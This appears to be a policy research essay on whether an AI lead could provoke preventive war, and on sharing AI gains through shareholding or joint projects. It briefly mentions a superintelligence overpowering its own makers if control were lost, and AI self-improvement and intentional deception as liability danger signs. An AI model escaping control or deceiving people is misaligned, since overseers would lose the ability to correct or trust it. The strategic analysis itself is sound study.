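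Fearon points out that the declining state has a commitment problem too. In this example, the rising state would expect 0.8 from a later war, so it would concede 0.2 rather than fight. If the declining state could commit to fighting over any smaller offer, it would get that share and have no need to attack today. But this threat isn't believable, because by then the declining state would do no better by fighting than by accepting nothing.

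Growth makes a given shift in power more dangerous. With p = 0.6, the declining state attacks if its chance of winning is due to fall by more than this:

| Later prize (G) | Fall in the chance of winning that triggers war |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40 percentage points |
| 2 | 20 points |
| 4 | 10 points |
| 10 | 4 points |

This complicates the argument from abundance, which holds that a larger total makes sharing easier, because a larger future total also makes it more valuable to be strong when it is divided. The example assumes that each unit is worth as much as the last. If both states had satiable goals, the leader would lose little by keeping its promise and might well keep it, but the rival's future would still depend on the leader doing so.

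### How the cost of war limits what a leader can promise

In the example, the condition for war doesn't depend on the cost of war, because the rising state can use its rival's fear of a later war to give it less. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, instead assumes that the prize stays the same size from year to year, that war destroys a fraction of it, and that the declining state keeps whatever peace saves. He finds that patient states fight if the shift in the probability of victory, multiplied by the fraction of the prize that survives a war, exceeds the fraction destroyed. If war would destroy 10% of the prize, a shift of just over 11 percentage points is enough. At 20%, the shift has to exceed 25 points, and at 50% or more, no shift is large enough.

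Powell shows that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one round to the next is larger than what the two sides would save by not fighting. A slower shift gives them time to adjust their bargain in small steps.

This is mostly reassuring for two nuclear powers, since an all-out war between them could easily destroy half of what they were fighting over. It is less reassuring about sabotage. A cyberattack that delayed a rival's AI project might destroy very little, so a government might consider one worthwhile even to prevent a modest shift in power.

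The less destructive a war would be, the less a leading state can credibly promise to share. This also limits peaceful bargains. A state with a 90% chance of winning a war that would destroy half the prize expects 45% from fighting, so it would give its rival up to 55% to avoid war. If war would destroy only a tenth of the prize, it would give up at most 19%. If AI gave it certain victory with almost no destruction, the most it would give up to avoid war would be close to zero, and any share the rival received would depend on the leading state's goodwill.

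Fearon mentions one remedy that does not depend on goodwill. A rising state can transfer some of the sources of its new strength, so that the balance of power shifts less. European diplomats once did this through "compensation", in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. The equivalent for AI would be to share chips or models. Sharing profits would change the military balance little unless the recipient spent the money on arms. But in the race models, transferring capability can narrow the leader's margin and so reduce its safety. The kind of sharing that best addresses the commitment problem may therefore make an accident more likely.

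Transfers of power can themselves create a commitment problem. In 1939 Stalin demanded small islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Powell finds that such concessions lead to war only if a single one changes the balance of power abruptly, as the loss of a mountain pass might. This suggests that a government sharing AI capability should share it in small instalments.

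### From an economic lead to a military one

The theory applies to AI only if a lead in the technology would cause a large, rapid shift in military power. It could do so through economic growth, an argument Tom Davidson sets out in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Over recent history, most countries have grown roughly exponentially, and two economies that grow at the same exponential rate keep the same relative size. AGI could change this, because a country could spend its output on AI workers and robots, which would produce more output to spend on building more of them. Growth would then speed up as an economy got larger, so the larger economy would widen its lead.

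Davidson illustrates this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output and k sets how strongly size feeds growth. Suppose one country starts at 3 and another at 2, with k = 0.01, so that they initially grow by 3% and 2% a year:

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 25 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| 30 | 30 | 5 | 6 |
| 32 | 75 | 5.6 | 13.5 |
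| 33 | 300 | 5.9 | 51 |

The follower sees its rival pull ahead gradually for 25 years, and then the gap widens more in one year than in all the years before. Real economies would hit limits that the equation leaves out, and Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

Davidson also considers the objection that if the other countries trade freely among themselves, they grow as one large economy, so the leader needs more than half of world output to outgrow them. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and estimates that a similar change would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

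Davidson finds one objection most convincing, which is that the technology would spread to other countries. Followers can copy what the leader had to invent, and American companies would compete to sell their AI to factories in Germany or India, where much of the new machinery would then be built. He concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest only through a large, coordinated effort to stop this spread. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replied that spying and imitation happen at a human pace, which may be too slow to offset a lead that grows at the pace of AI.

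*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models the same contest between forces that widen a lead and forces that erode it. The lead can grow because AI improves itself, because wide use of AI generates lessons that improve it, or because AI income pays for more hardware. In simulations with thousands of combinations of assumptions, the lead faded in only 20% to 24% of runs. In 39% to 62%, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. Sytsma drew the assumptions evenly from very wide ranges, so these percentages are not probabilities. Whether the lead faded depended on how strong this feedback was, and a head start of 24 months instead of three made almost no difference. A longer head start mainly made large gaps larger.

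If the leader's income were a hundred times the follower's, and it put a tenth of that into hardware, it would spend as much in one year as the follower produced in ten years. It could outspend the follower's armed forces just as easily. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected the military effects even sooner. He predicted in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, including missile defences good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence.

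That last prediction matters a great deal because even a hundredfold lead in income does not give the leader military dominance if the follower can still destroy the leader's cities.

### Reasons to expect a slower shift

Sceptics doubt that any country will get such a lead. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* argues that breakaway dominance requires a breakthrough that its owner can defend, and that there may not be one. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* expects several centres of power in the coming decades, and argues that China's pursuit of AI leadership does not threaten America's existence because American nuclear weapons still deter an attack.

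Current evidence on the gap partly supports both sides. In May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance and China had 15%, according to CFR's *The AI Balance of Power*. (GPU clusters are the linked processors that train and run AI models.) Goujon and colleagues also rate the G7 and its partners dominant in semiconductors and cloud computing, but they find parity in the models themselves and put China ahead in energy, raw materials and connected devices. A fivefold advantage in computing power had therefore not produced a commanding lead in models, which supports the sceptics. But if Sytsma is right that wide deployment and reinvestment can make a lead grow without self-improving AI, a runaway lead is still possible despite parity in models, and China might be the one to gain it.

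Adoption also takes time. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* argues that AGI could cause strategic surprise only if its uses are visible and built into military capabilities. Even if an AI designs a better submarine, a navy still has to build, test and crew it. Under Powell's condition, these delays matter because they reduce how much power shifts before governments can renegotiate. If AI's military effects arrived over 15 years and the two countries stayed a few months apart throughout, neither would have much to gain from a preventive war.

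But a government that wrongly believed a threshold was near would still be tempted to attack. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* adds that governments partly determine, for example through export controls, how hard it is to catch up. Controls that slow a rival's progress also make the shift in power larger and give the rival more reason to expect one.

### The Manhattan Trap

Some Americans have called for a national project, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to build superintelligence before China does. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress set up a similar project to build AGI. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the assumptions behind such a project and argues that they are reasons against it.

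Their argument about war goes as follows:

1. A race makes sense only if superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage.
2. Such an advantage would have to arrive too suddenly for rivals to match it, and would have to overcome their nuclear deterrents.
3. Rivals who understood this would see the project as a threat to their survival.
4. They would therefore have reason to stop it by force before it succeeded.

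Katzke and Futerman allow three exceptions: the rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, the project might stay secret, or the rivals might think they could win the race themselves. They consider secrecy unlikely because of the scale of the data centres, and the first exception contradicts the assumption that states know what is at stake. If the rivals think they could win, the country that started the race could not be sure of winning.

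They argue from the same premises that a system able to overpower a great power's armed forces could also overpower the country that built it, if its makers lost control. They conclude that informed governments would prefer that nobody built superintelligence, and would race only if they expected others to. They call this a trust dilemma and propose an agreement with inspections to resolve it.

The fourth step is the weakest. A great power that attacked American data centres would risk nuclear retaliation, which threatens its survival at least as much as superintelligence might. Katzke and Futerman reply that it might expect to avoid escalation by using only cyberweapons or conventional missiles. That is possible, but the attacker would be relying on American restraint, and a cautious government might prefer to bet on the technology arriving late or on catching up. Katzke and Futerman's proposal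 also depends on inspectors being able to tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI. They think this would be easy, although the same data centres and much of the same research serve both.

In their account, sharing profits would not help much, because a state that fears for its survival cannot spend its share if it loses. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* uses Fearon's theory to reach the same conclusion. It argues that other countries would much prefer a guaranteed share of the leader's abundance to risking a nuclear war, but that no treaty would bind a leader with a decisive strategic advantage.

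### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose to make the threat of attack part of the solution. They predict that great powers will not let a rival develop superintelligence alone. According to Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, they expect states to respond with cyberattacks on data centres, or even physical strikes on computing and energy facilities. The three call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They argue that if every government expects sabotage, none will try for dominance. To keep this stable, they recommend that governments make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see more of what happens inside them.

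If a laggard could always halt the leader's project, the leader would have a continuing reason to keep its promises, and the laggard would not need to take them on trust. This would address the commitment problem by making a deal to share profits much more credible.

But the power to sabotage may not last, because the leader's AI may eventually be able to defend itself. A government that strikes too early, though, may start a war over a harmless project. The timing is hard to judge because the government must recognise that a rival's research is approaching a danger point that nobody has defined, using information the rival wants to hide. Nuclear deterrence avoids this problem because it threatens retaliation for an attack, which is usually easy to recognise. Sytsma found that a follower's economic countermeasures work much better while its gap with the leader is small. If that also holds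 for sabotage, governments have a reason to strike early and on weak evidence.

A leader that expects sabotage also has reasons to spread out its data centres, bury them and conceal its progress, which would remove the transparency the scheme needs. And if both sides can disable each other's projects, each may want to strike first. In Fearon's model, no peaceful bargain is secure once the advantage of striking first exceeds the combined costs of fighting. For example, if a state would win 65% of the time when it attacks first and 35% of the time when it is attacked first, no bargain is secure if the two sides' costs add up to less than 30% of the prize. Fearon doubts that governments often reason this way. He finds that even in July 1914, leaders who believed strongly in the advantage of attacking did not treat war as unavoidable for that reason.

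Analysts close to government now discuss such attacks openly. *Superpowers and AGI*, a 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, examines how the United States and China might gain or lose power as AGI arrives. Its lead author, Jacob Stokes, is a former White House official. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes passages from the report on what the United States could do if China were about to reach AGI first. According to one, cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", while another describes missiles and bombs as the final and most dangerous option. The quoted passages read more like a ranking of options by risk than the recommendation the headline suggests.

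The distinction meant little in Beijing, where the state newspaper Global Times ran an editorial, *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, that called such talk "indistinguishable from terrorism" and stressed the think tank's ties to American officials. TechRadar asked whether China would be equally entitled to bomb American data centres, and noted that Iranian missiles had already hit some belonging to Amazon. Iran hit them as part of a war rather than to stop AGI, but its attack shows that governments regard data centres as targets.

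### How often states have attacked nuclear programmes

The closest precedent for attacking a rival's AI project is attacking its nuclear programme. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, 2010) collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. States were more likely to attack or consider it when the two had fought before, when their foreign policies diverged, and when the country seeking the bomb was highly autocratic. The first two conditions partly apply to the United States and China, which fought each other in Korea, and American officials would say the third applies to China.

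Governments have been more willing to consider such attacks than to carry them out against strong opponents. Ten states have built nuclear weapons, and no foreign government deliberately bombed any of their programmes before the first weapon was ready. American officials discussed attacking the Soviet programme in the 1940s and the Chinese one in 1963 and 1964, and decided against both. The Soviet Union considered striking China's nuclear sites in 1969, when China had only a few weapons, but did not attack.

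The best-known attacks all hit countries that had no nuclear weapons:

| Year | Attacker | Target | Already at war? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1943 | Allies | German-run heavy-water plant in Norway | Yes |
| 1980 | Iran | Iraq's Osirak reactor | Yes |
| 1981 | Israel | Iraq's Osirak reactor | No active fighting |
| 1984–88 | Iraq | Iran's Bushehr reactors | Yes |
| 1991 | United States and allies | Iraqi nuclear sites | Yes |
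| 2007 | Israel | Syrian reactor | No active fighting |
| 2025 | Israel, then the United States | Iranian enrichment sites | Attack began the war |

Four of the seven took place during wars that had started for other reasons. Israel's 1981 raid also backfired, since Iraq responded by starting a larger and more secret weapons programme.

This record suggests that China and the United States are unlikely to launch a preventive strike on each other's AI projects, because each would be attacking a country that can retaliate with nuclear weapons. While it still had a nuclear monopoly, the United States let the Soviet Union develop the bomb, which was a large shift in power. The comparison with AI isn't exact, because a new nuclear power could deter the United States but not disarm it, whereas a country with superintelligence might be able to disarm its rivals. Covert sabotage is less risky than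 bombing. Around 2009 and 2010, the Stuxnet computer worm destroyed roughly 1,000 Iranian centrifuges without starting a war. So covert attacks on AI projects look considerably more likely than open ones.

### The case for one state far ahead

If fast shifts and close contests endanger peace, it might be safer for one state to lead by so much that nobody challenges it. Concentration between countries would then prevent war, which would be a reason against sharing benefits. The political scientist A. F. K. Organski proposed a general version of this idea in 1958. His theory, now called power transition theory, holds that great powers are most likely to fight when a dissatisfied challenger catches up with the dominant state. Organski and Jacek Kugler tested it in *The War Ledger* (1980) on the leading powers since 1860. They found major wars only in periods when one contender was overtaking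 another, and in about half of those periods.

The years after 1991 seem to fit the idea that a large lead discourages conflict. The United States had no equal, and no great powers fought each other. William Wohlforth argued in 1999 that the American lead was so large that other states saw no point in competing for primacy. Similarly, in the race models, a laggard with too little chance of winning doesn't take risks. Anthropic applies this idea to China, arguing that engagement on safety is most likely to succeed if democracies hold a clear lead. Anthropic would benefit commercially from the export controls that would help preserve such a lead, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

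The evidence is weaker than it looks because the United States and the Soviet Union also avoided war for four decades when they were much more evenly matched. Nuclear weapons may explain the peace between great powers in both periods. The era of American dominance also wasn't peaceful for everyone. Nuno Monteiro calculated in 2011 that the United States had been at war for 13 of the 22 years since the Cold War ended, always against much weaker states.

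American dominance in 1991 also came about unusually, through the collapse of the Soviet Union. The United States did not have to pull away from a rival that could see the shift coming and was able to act. A country that seeks an overwhelming lead in AI would have to get through the period when the commitment problem is most severe. Power transition theory describes how safe the world would be once one state was far ahead, but gives little guidance on how to get there.

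Soviet leaders saw their country fall behind during the 1980s and made concessions rather than start a war. This counts against any strong version of the preventive-war argument. Their thousands of nuclear warheads probably helped, because they could lose their empire without being exposed to conquest. An AI lead that threatened China's nuclear forces would deprive Chinese leaders of that reassurance.

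In a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating AGI development could make relations between the powers more stable by shortening the dangerous period. Other contributors to the volume think the race itself is the greater danger. A faster transition is better if the main risk is a long period in which nobody knows who is ahead. But Powell's condition implies the opposite, because a faster transition means a larger shift in power between one round of bargaining and the next. Speed would then help only if the change came too fast for a rival to organise an attack.

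Powell's model also suggests that a dominant state may be dissatisfied, which he defines as expecting more from a war than it has now. Suppose the United States and China each have half of what they dispute, and AI raises the American chance of winning a war from 50% to 80%. If the war would destroy a tenth of what is at stake, fighting would be worth 72% of the original total to the United States, more than the 50% it has. China could keep the peace by conceding another 22 percentage points, and a rational Chinese government would do so. Benefits would then flow from the weaker state to the stronger one, the opposite of what is intended in proposals for benefit sharing.

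## Letting rivals own shares in AI companies

A share in a company is a claim on its profits that courts can already enforce. A country that wanted to share AI's gains with a rival could therefore let the rival's investors buy into its AI companies, instead of promising yearly payments under a new treaty. Bostrom calls this approach Open Global Investment. He offers it as a stopgap for the years before superintelligence and as an alternative to a state-run project like the Manhattan Project, so his paper is partly a case against nationalising the industry. Much of this arrangement already exists, since investors in many countries can buy shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet.

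### How the model would work

In Bostrom's main example, a company called AGI Corp trades on a stock exchange, and investors anywhere in the world, including foreign governments, may buy its shares. He would encourage even strategic rivals to buy them, perhaps up to 20% of the company per country. The company would remain subject to American law. The US government could forbid a product or halt development until the company met safety standards, so a risky step would need the consent of both the company and the government.

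AGI Corp's shares would all earn profits but carry different numbers of votes, for example 1, 10 or 1,000. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares. Bostrom suggests reserving shares with more votes for founders and for citizens of countries that accept common rules on responsible AI. At 1,000 votes a share, founders who owned 0.1% of the company would have half the votes. Foreigners could therefore receive most of the profits but have almost no control. Bostrom would prefer both profits and votes to be spread widely.

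Investors from a rival country would need to believe that the host government would let them keep what they had bought. Bostrom lists many ways to discourage expropriation, in which a government takes property, or its value, from the owners. American leaders could pledge, ideally in laws and treaties, not to nationalise the company, tax its profits away or force foreigners to sell. The company could place intellectual property with holding companies overseas. It could also build data centres in several countries, whose governments could seize them if the American government broke its word.

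Foreign countries could even hold cryptographic keys to the American data centres. Suppose nine countries each used a key to send a regular signal, and the machines stopped unless they received at least four signals. Six countries could then shut the company down by withholding their signals, but no single rival could.

These devices would protect investors by making a seizure less rewarding. They would not get anyone's money back, and they would work only while the host government still needed the foreign data centres or could not remove the locks on its own. They would also weaken security, because every extra country that holds a copy of an advanced model gives thieves another place to steal it from.

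### One company or several

Bostrom describes two models, one with a single AGI company and one with several, and does not choose between them. In the first, the US government would help one company build a big lead by subsidising it, letting it buy competitors despite antitrust law, and restricting other developers' access to advanced chips. That company could slow down at a dangerous point because nobody would be close behind. In the second, the government would leave the companies to compete, as it mostly does now. Customers would keep more of the gains, but a company that paused for safety might lose its market to a less careful one.

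The choice also matters to foreign investors. If several companies compete, an investor who wants a given share of the eventual winner has to buy that share of every contender. If there is only one company, the problem is political, because the US government would be inviting China to invest in an American champion while withholding chips from Chinese companies. The Chinese government would be very unlikely to see that as an offer of partnership. A monopoly would also give whoever controlled it a dangerous amount of power.

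### Why shareholders might race less

Bostrom's reasons for expecting a less dangerous rivalry add up to this argument:

1. If foreign governments and members of their elites own shares in the leading AI company, they gain when it succeeds.
2. If the shares carry votes, the owners also get some say in what the company builds and sells.
3. A country that gains money and influence from a rival's success loses less by coming second.
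4. Countries that lose less by coming second take fewer risks to win and have less reason to sabotage the leader.

The race models support the fourth premise, but they also imply that reducing the risk substantially would take extensive sharing. In the earlier example of two rivals with maximum enmity, the risk of disaster was 75%. If investors in each country owned 20% of the other's leading company, the same formula gives a risk of 67%, even assuming that the whole prize consists of profits. A 20% limit might make foreign ownership acceptable to Congress, but it would keep ownership far below the near-equal split that calms the most hostile rivals.

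Taxes would further reduce the rival's share of profits, because the country where a company is incorporated collects most of the tax on them. At the present federal rate, the US Treasury would take 21 cents of each dollar of profit, and a country with the maximum 20% stake would receive at most about 16 cents.

The second premise is weaker than the first, because a minority shareholder has little say over how a company's systems are used, and the host government could reduce that influence further. Bostrom explains that the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a government panel, can block foreign stakes in defence companies or restrict foreign owners' votes and access to information. If AI became central to national security, American officials would be most likely to withhold the influence that might reassure a rival.

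Bostrom thinks today's foreign shareholdings are far from enough to make America's rivals give up their own AGI projects. He argues only that rivals would have stronger reasons to race if their competitor were a national project or a privately held company that offered them nothing. That is plausible, but a slightly weaker incentive to race may not change what a government does.

### Whether open shareholding is more equal

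Bostrom also argues that open shareholding would be fairer than a project owned by the American state. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone owns the same amount, to 1, when one person owns everything. The coefficient for world wealth is about 0.89. Shares are more concentrated than other wealth, so he estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for world share ownership. A project in which every American held an equal stake, and nobody else held any, would have a coefficient of 0.96.

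When one group owns everything in equal parts, the coefficient is 1 minus the group's share of the population. Americans make up 4.2% of the world's people, which gives 0.958. If Americans owned a fraction x of the project and everyone else owned the rest in equal parts, the coefficient would be x − 0.042. With that formula, it is easy to add some cases that Bostrom leaves out:

| Arrangement | Gini coefficient |
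|---|---|
| World share ownership (Bostrom's estimate) | 0.90–0.92 |
| National project, all profits divided equally among Americans | 0.96 |
| National project, 5% of profits divided equally among everyone else | 0.91 |
| National project, 10% of profits divided equally among everyone else | 0.86 |
| Votes in a company where seven founders hold 50.1% and other votes follow world share ownership | 0.95–0.96 |

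A national project that gave away 5% of its profits would be about as equal as open shareholding. Bostrom would answer that governments also tax shareholders and spend the revenue on people who own no shares, so open shareholding is more equal than his figure implies. That is true, but equality then depends much more on how governments use the money under either arrangement than on who owns the company.

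Bostrom applies his comparison to influence as well as money, but shareholders have influence in proportion to their shares only if every share carries the same vote. The last row, on control, uses the proportion of votes that Anthropic gave its founders in 2026, which removes nearly all of the advantage over a national project.

Bostrom's estimate also assumes that ownership of AI companies would be distributed like ownership of other companies, but founders and early investors usually hold a much larger share of young companies. More importantly for the risk of war, the coefficient measures inequality between individuals, whatever country they live in. If millions of Europeans bought AI shares, world ownership would become more equal even if nobody in China bought any.

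### Freezing one country's holdings

In 2022 Western governments showed how quickly a host country can block a rival from using assets held there. Within days of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States, the European Union and their partners froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, nearly half the total. Russia remained the legal owner but could not sell or spend them. In 2024 the G7 countries agreed to lend Ukraine $50 billion, to be repaid with income from the frozen assets.

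Most of the obstacles that Bostrom proposes would not prevent a freeze like this. They are meant to stop the US government from taking over a whole company, which would hurt American and allied investors too. Those investors would lose little if the government froze only the Chinese shares. Shares listed in New York are mostly electronic entries in an American clearing system, so officials could freeze them by sending orders to financial firms, without needing access to a data centre. To defend China's shares, the countries with keys to the data centres would have to shut down a company they partly owned.

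A defender of the model could reply that the freeze punished an invasion, and that Russia could use its reserves freely until then. A Chinese government that planned no war could expect to keep its shares, while losing them would be a real cost of attacking Taiwan. But Russia invaded when nearly half its reserves were held where other governments could freeze them, possibly because its leaders did not expect a freeze on that scale. Governments will expect one in future, and those that fear it will keep less of their money where a rival can reach it. Central banks bought more than 1,000 tonnes of gold in 2022 and again in each of the next two years, partly because foreign governments cannot freeze gold in a country's own vaults.

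The United States has also acted against a Chinese owner in peacetime. In 2024 Congress ordered ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, to sell the app's American business or accept a ban, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Bostrom wants the host government to promise not to force foreign shareholders to sell, but investors in Beijing would have to weigh that promise against the TikTok law.

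Foreign shares would be safer if each side's holdings in the other's companies were worth about the same. Washington would hesitate to freeze Chinese stakes in American AI companies if Beijing could freeze equally valuable American stakes in Chinese ones. Russia retaliated this way after 2022, trapping Western investors' money in restricted accounts. Balanced holdings would require both governments to open their AI industries to each other's investors.

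Even if a rival's dividends were perfectly safe, they would not give it military security. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that the first project to build superintelligence might be able to disarm every other military power without bloodshed, though it calls this idea speculative. If the stronger state promised not to do this, company law would not make the promise credible, because the courts that enforce the law belong to that state.

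### Personal stakes and the price of protecting them

Bostrom relies more on the self-interest of powerful people than on the goodwill of governments. Multinational companies that build expensive projects in countries with unreliable courts sometimes bring in prominent local families as co-investors, which gives those families a reason to oppose seizure of the project. If politicians and business leaders in many countries owned shares in AGI Corp, he argues, they would press their governments to leave it alone.

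Shared ownership works best in the host country, where wealthy shareholders can lobby the government that might carry out a seizure. In a rival country, shareholders who want peace may be no more able to prevent war than British bankers were in 1914. Russia continued its war in Ukraine after many of its richest businessmen lost the use of houses, yachts and companies in the West in 2022.

China's leaders have been even less willing to defer to business. In 2020, the authorities halted the record share offering of Ant Group soon after the billionaire Jack Ma, whose company it was, criticised financial regulators. The Communist Party has reportedly limited the promotion of officials whose close relatives hold large assets abroad. The Chinese officials with the most influence over a decision to race or attack are therefore among the people least able to own American AI shares.

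Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design of digital money, objects to the model on moral grounds. He thinks that founders and early investors in AGI companies have made a catastrophe more likely, and that the model would legitimise their reward. Dai says he declined an invitation to invest in Anthropic at an early stage for this reason. Singh reports in *Anthropic's $1.33 trillion IPO puts early investors in line for gains* that the company was valued at $461 million in its first funding round, in 2021. By its stock-market listing in November 2026, it was worth more than 3,000 times as much, although early investors' stakes had shrunk as the company issued new shares.

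Bostrom wants governments to rule out confiscatory taxes on AI companies. In his reply to Dai, he argued that economic rewards rarely depend on effects on catastrophic risk, and that governments should not confiscate money from people who acted within the existing rules. He thought blaming them was a better response. He would accept higher taxes on the largest fortunes, such as an extra 10 percentage points on gains above $1 trillion.

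That answers the complaint about the past better than the worry about incentives. Someone deciding today whether to start another AI company would see governments promising to protect the profits. Liability could change the incentive without confiscation. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed that a company whose AI causes harm H should pay damages of (M + H)F^N, where policy sets M and F, and N is the number of danger signs, out of a list of eight, that contributed to the harm. The list includes self-improvement and intentional deception. If F were 2, three danger signs would multiply the damages by eight. But liability can only deter a company that expects to be able to pay and to face a working court afterwards.

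Investment also speeds up development by funding it. When Anthropic listed, it sold 956 million new shares and existing shareholders sold only about 24 million (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates*, 2026), so nearly all the proceeds went to the company. A foreign government that wanted a stake without financing its rival's research would have to buy from existing shareholders. Even that would help the company a little by raising its share price, which makes it cheaper to raise money later.

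### Governments as joint owners

Governments could instead own an AI project together. In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar model such a project on Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the global communications satellite system. The United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964. Members put in capital and received satellite service, a return on their investment and access to the technology. Each member's share of the votes depended on its use of the system, which was at first estimated from telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1% of the votes, but for important decisions it also needed the support of other members holding 12.5%.

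The United States could have built the Intelsat satellite system alone, but it wanted a diplomatic victory over the Soviet Union. To get a quick agreement on favourable terms, it promised to renegotiate them later. It kept the promise, and new terms that took effect in 1973 capped its vote at 40%. This is a rare case of a dominant country giving up control of a strategic technology on schedule. But satellites never made the United States powerful enough to ignore its partners, as AGI might. Intelsat also did not include the main rival, the Soviet Union, which launched its own network, Intersputnik, in 1971, though it remained small.

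Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains a draft treaty based on this precedent. It divides ownership as follows:

| Owner | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| For sale to other countries, companies and individuals | 23% |

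Only countries would vote, in proportion to their equity. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six of the nine founding members. To stop the United States from taking over the project, leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centres, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted model. These protections are stronger than an ordinary shareholder's, but only American allies would have them.

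China could join as a non-founding member. If it didn't join but stayed in good standing, by not training the most advanced models without permission and not attacking members, it would receive part of the 10%. Half of the 10% would be divided equally among countries and half in proportion to population, so China, with about a sixth of the world's people, would get roughly 1% of the project. Even if China bought the entire 23% for sale, it could not block a major decision, because the nine founders would have 67% of the votes.

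China would therefore get a small share of the profits and no veto in return for giving up its own frontier models. Forethought's 2026 proposal also offers countries in good standing cheap access to AI systems and a commitment to respect their sovereignty, and it would shut all others out of AI-related trade. The proposal assumes, probably rightly, that Washington would not accept China as a founder. But this is a weakness in a plan for reducing great-power rivalry, because China would have to give up the most and would get the least reassurance.

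Bostrom acknowledges that other governments might see a joint project as more legitimate than an American company, and that they might pay less American tax on their share of the profits. But a joint project would need public money and slow negotiations, and it might have no private owners with a personal interest in defending it.

### Who could own what in late 2026

More American AI companies became publicly traded in 2026. Alphabet and Meta were already listed, and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, followed in June. Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) describes it as the first major frontier AI developer to go public. OpenAI postponed its listing. OpenAI's Sam Altman argued that going public at that time would be ill-advised, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic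 targets mega-IPO before US Thanksgiving holiday* (2026).

Anthropic separates profits from votes, as Bostrom proposes, but a few people control most of the votes on key matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) explains that ordinary shares carry one vote each, while the company's seven founders jointly direct a single share with 50.1% of the voting power on those matters. The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026) reports that the company's long-term benefit trust can appoint most of the board. Amazon owns close to 11% of the company and Alphabet nearly 10%, and Financial Express reports that they hold large blocks of non-voting stock. A country that bought a fifth of the ordinary shares would have at most about 10% of the votes on key matters.

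Several foreign states already own small stakes in American AI companies. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC has invested more than $4.5 billion in Anthropic and owns about 1% of it, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* (2026). Singh also lists Singapore's Temasek and MGX, an investor backed by the United Arab Emirates. Qatar's state fund joined Anthropic's September 2025 funding round, according to Semafor's *Qatar invests in Anthropic’s record $13B funding round* (2025). Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* (2025) lists MGX among OpenAI's investors too, and MGX bought into xAI in 2024 alongside state funds from Qatar and Oman. These holdings spread AI income beyond the United States, but none of the four states is competing with the United States for the lead in AI.

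Banks turned away institutions in mainland China and Hong Kong that tried to order shares in Anthropic's offering, or told them they were unlikely to receive any. Gestión's *Anthropic excluye a inversionistas de China y Hong Kong*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, attributes this partly to US arms-trade rules. The part open to the general public was limited to the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, Switzerland, the UK and parts of Europe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

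Chinese investors are not completely excluded. Banks had also refused Chinese orders for SpaceX's offering, but Gestión notes that Chinese investors could buy the shares once trading began. American investment screening focuses on control, board seats and access to sensitive technology, so it generally leaves small passive purchases alone. Nayar reports in *Anthropic IPO Reportedly Closed To China, Hong Kong Buyers, Mirroring SpaceX Playbook* that a Chinese technology founder's family office placed an order for Anthropic's offering through a trust in the British Virgin Islands. Others considered swaps, contracts that pay an investor the gain on a share they do not own. Hidden stakes like these can make individuals richer, but they give Beijing no votes and no recognised interest in the company's success.

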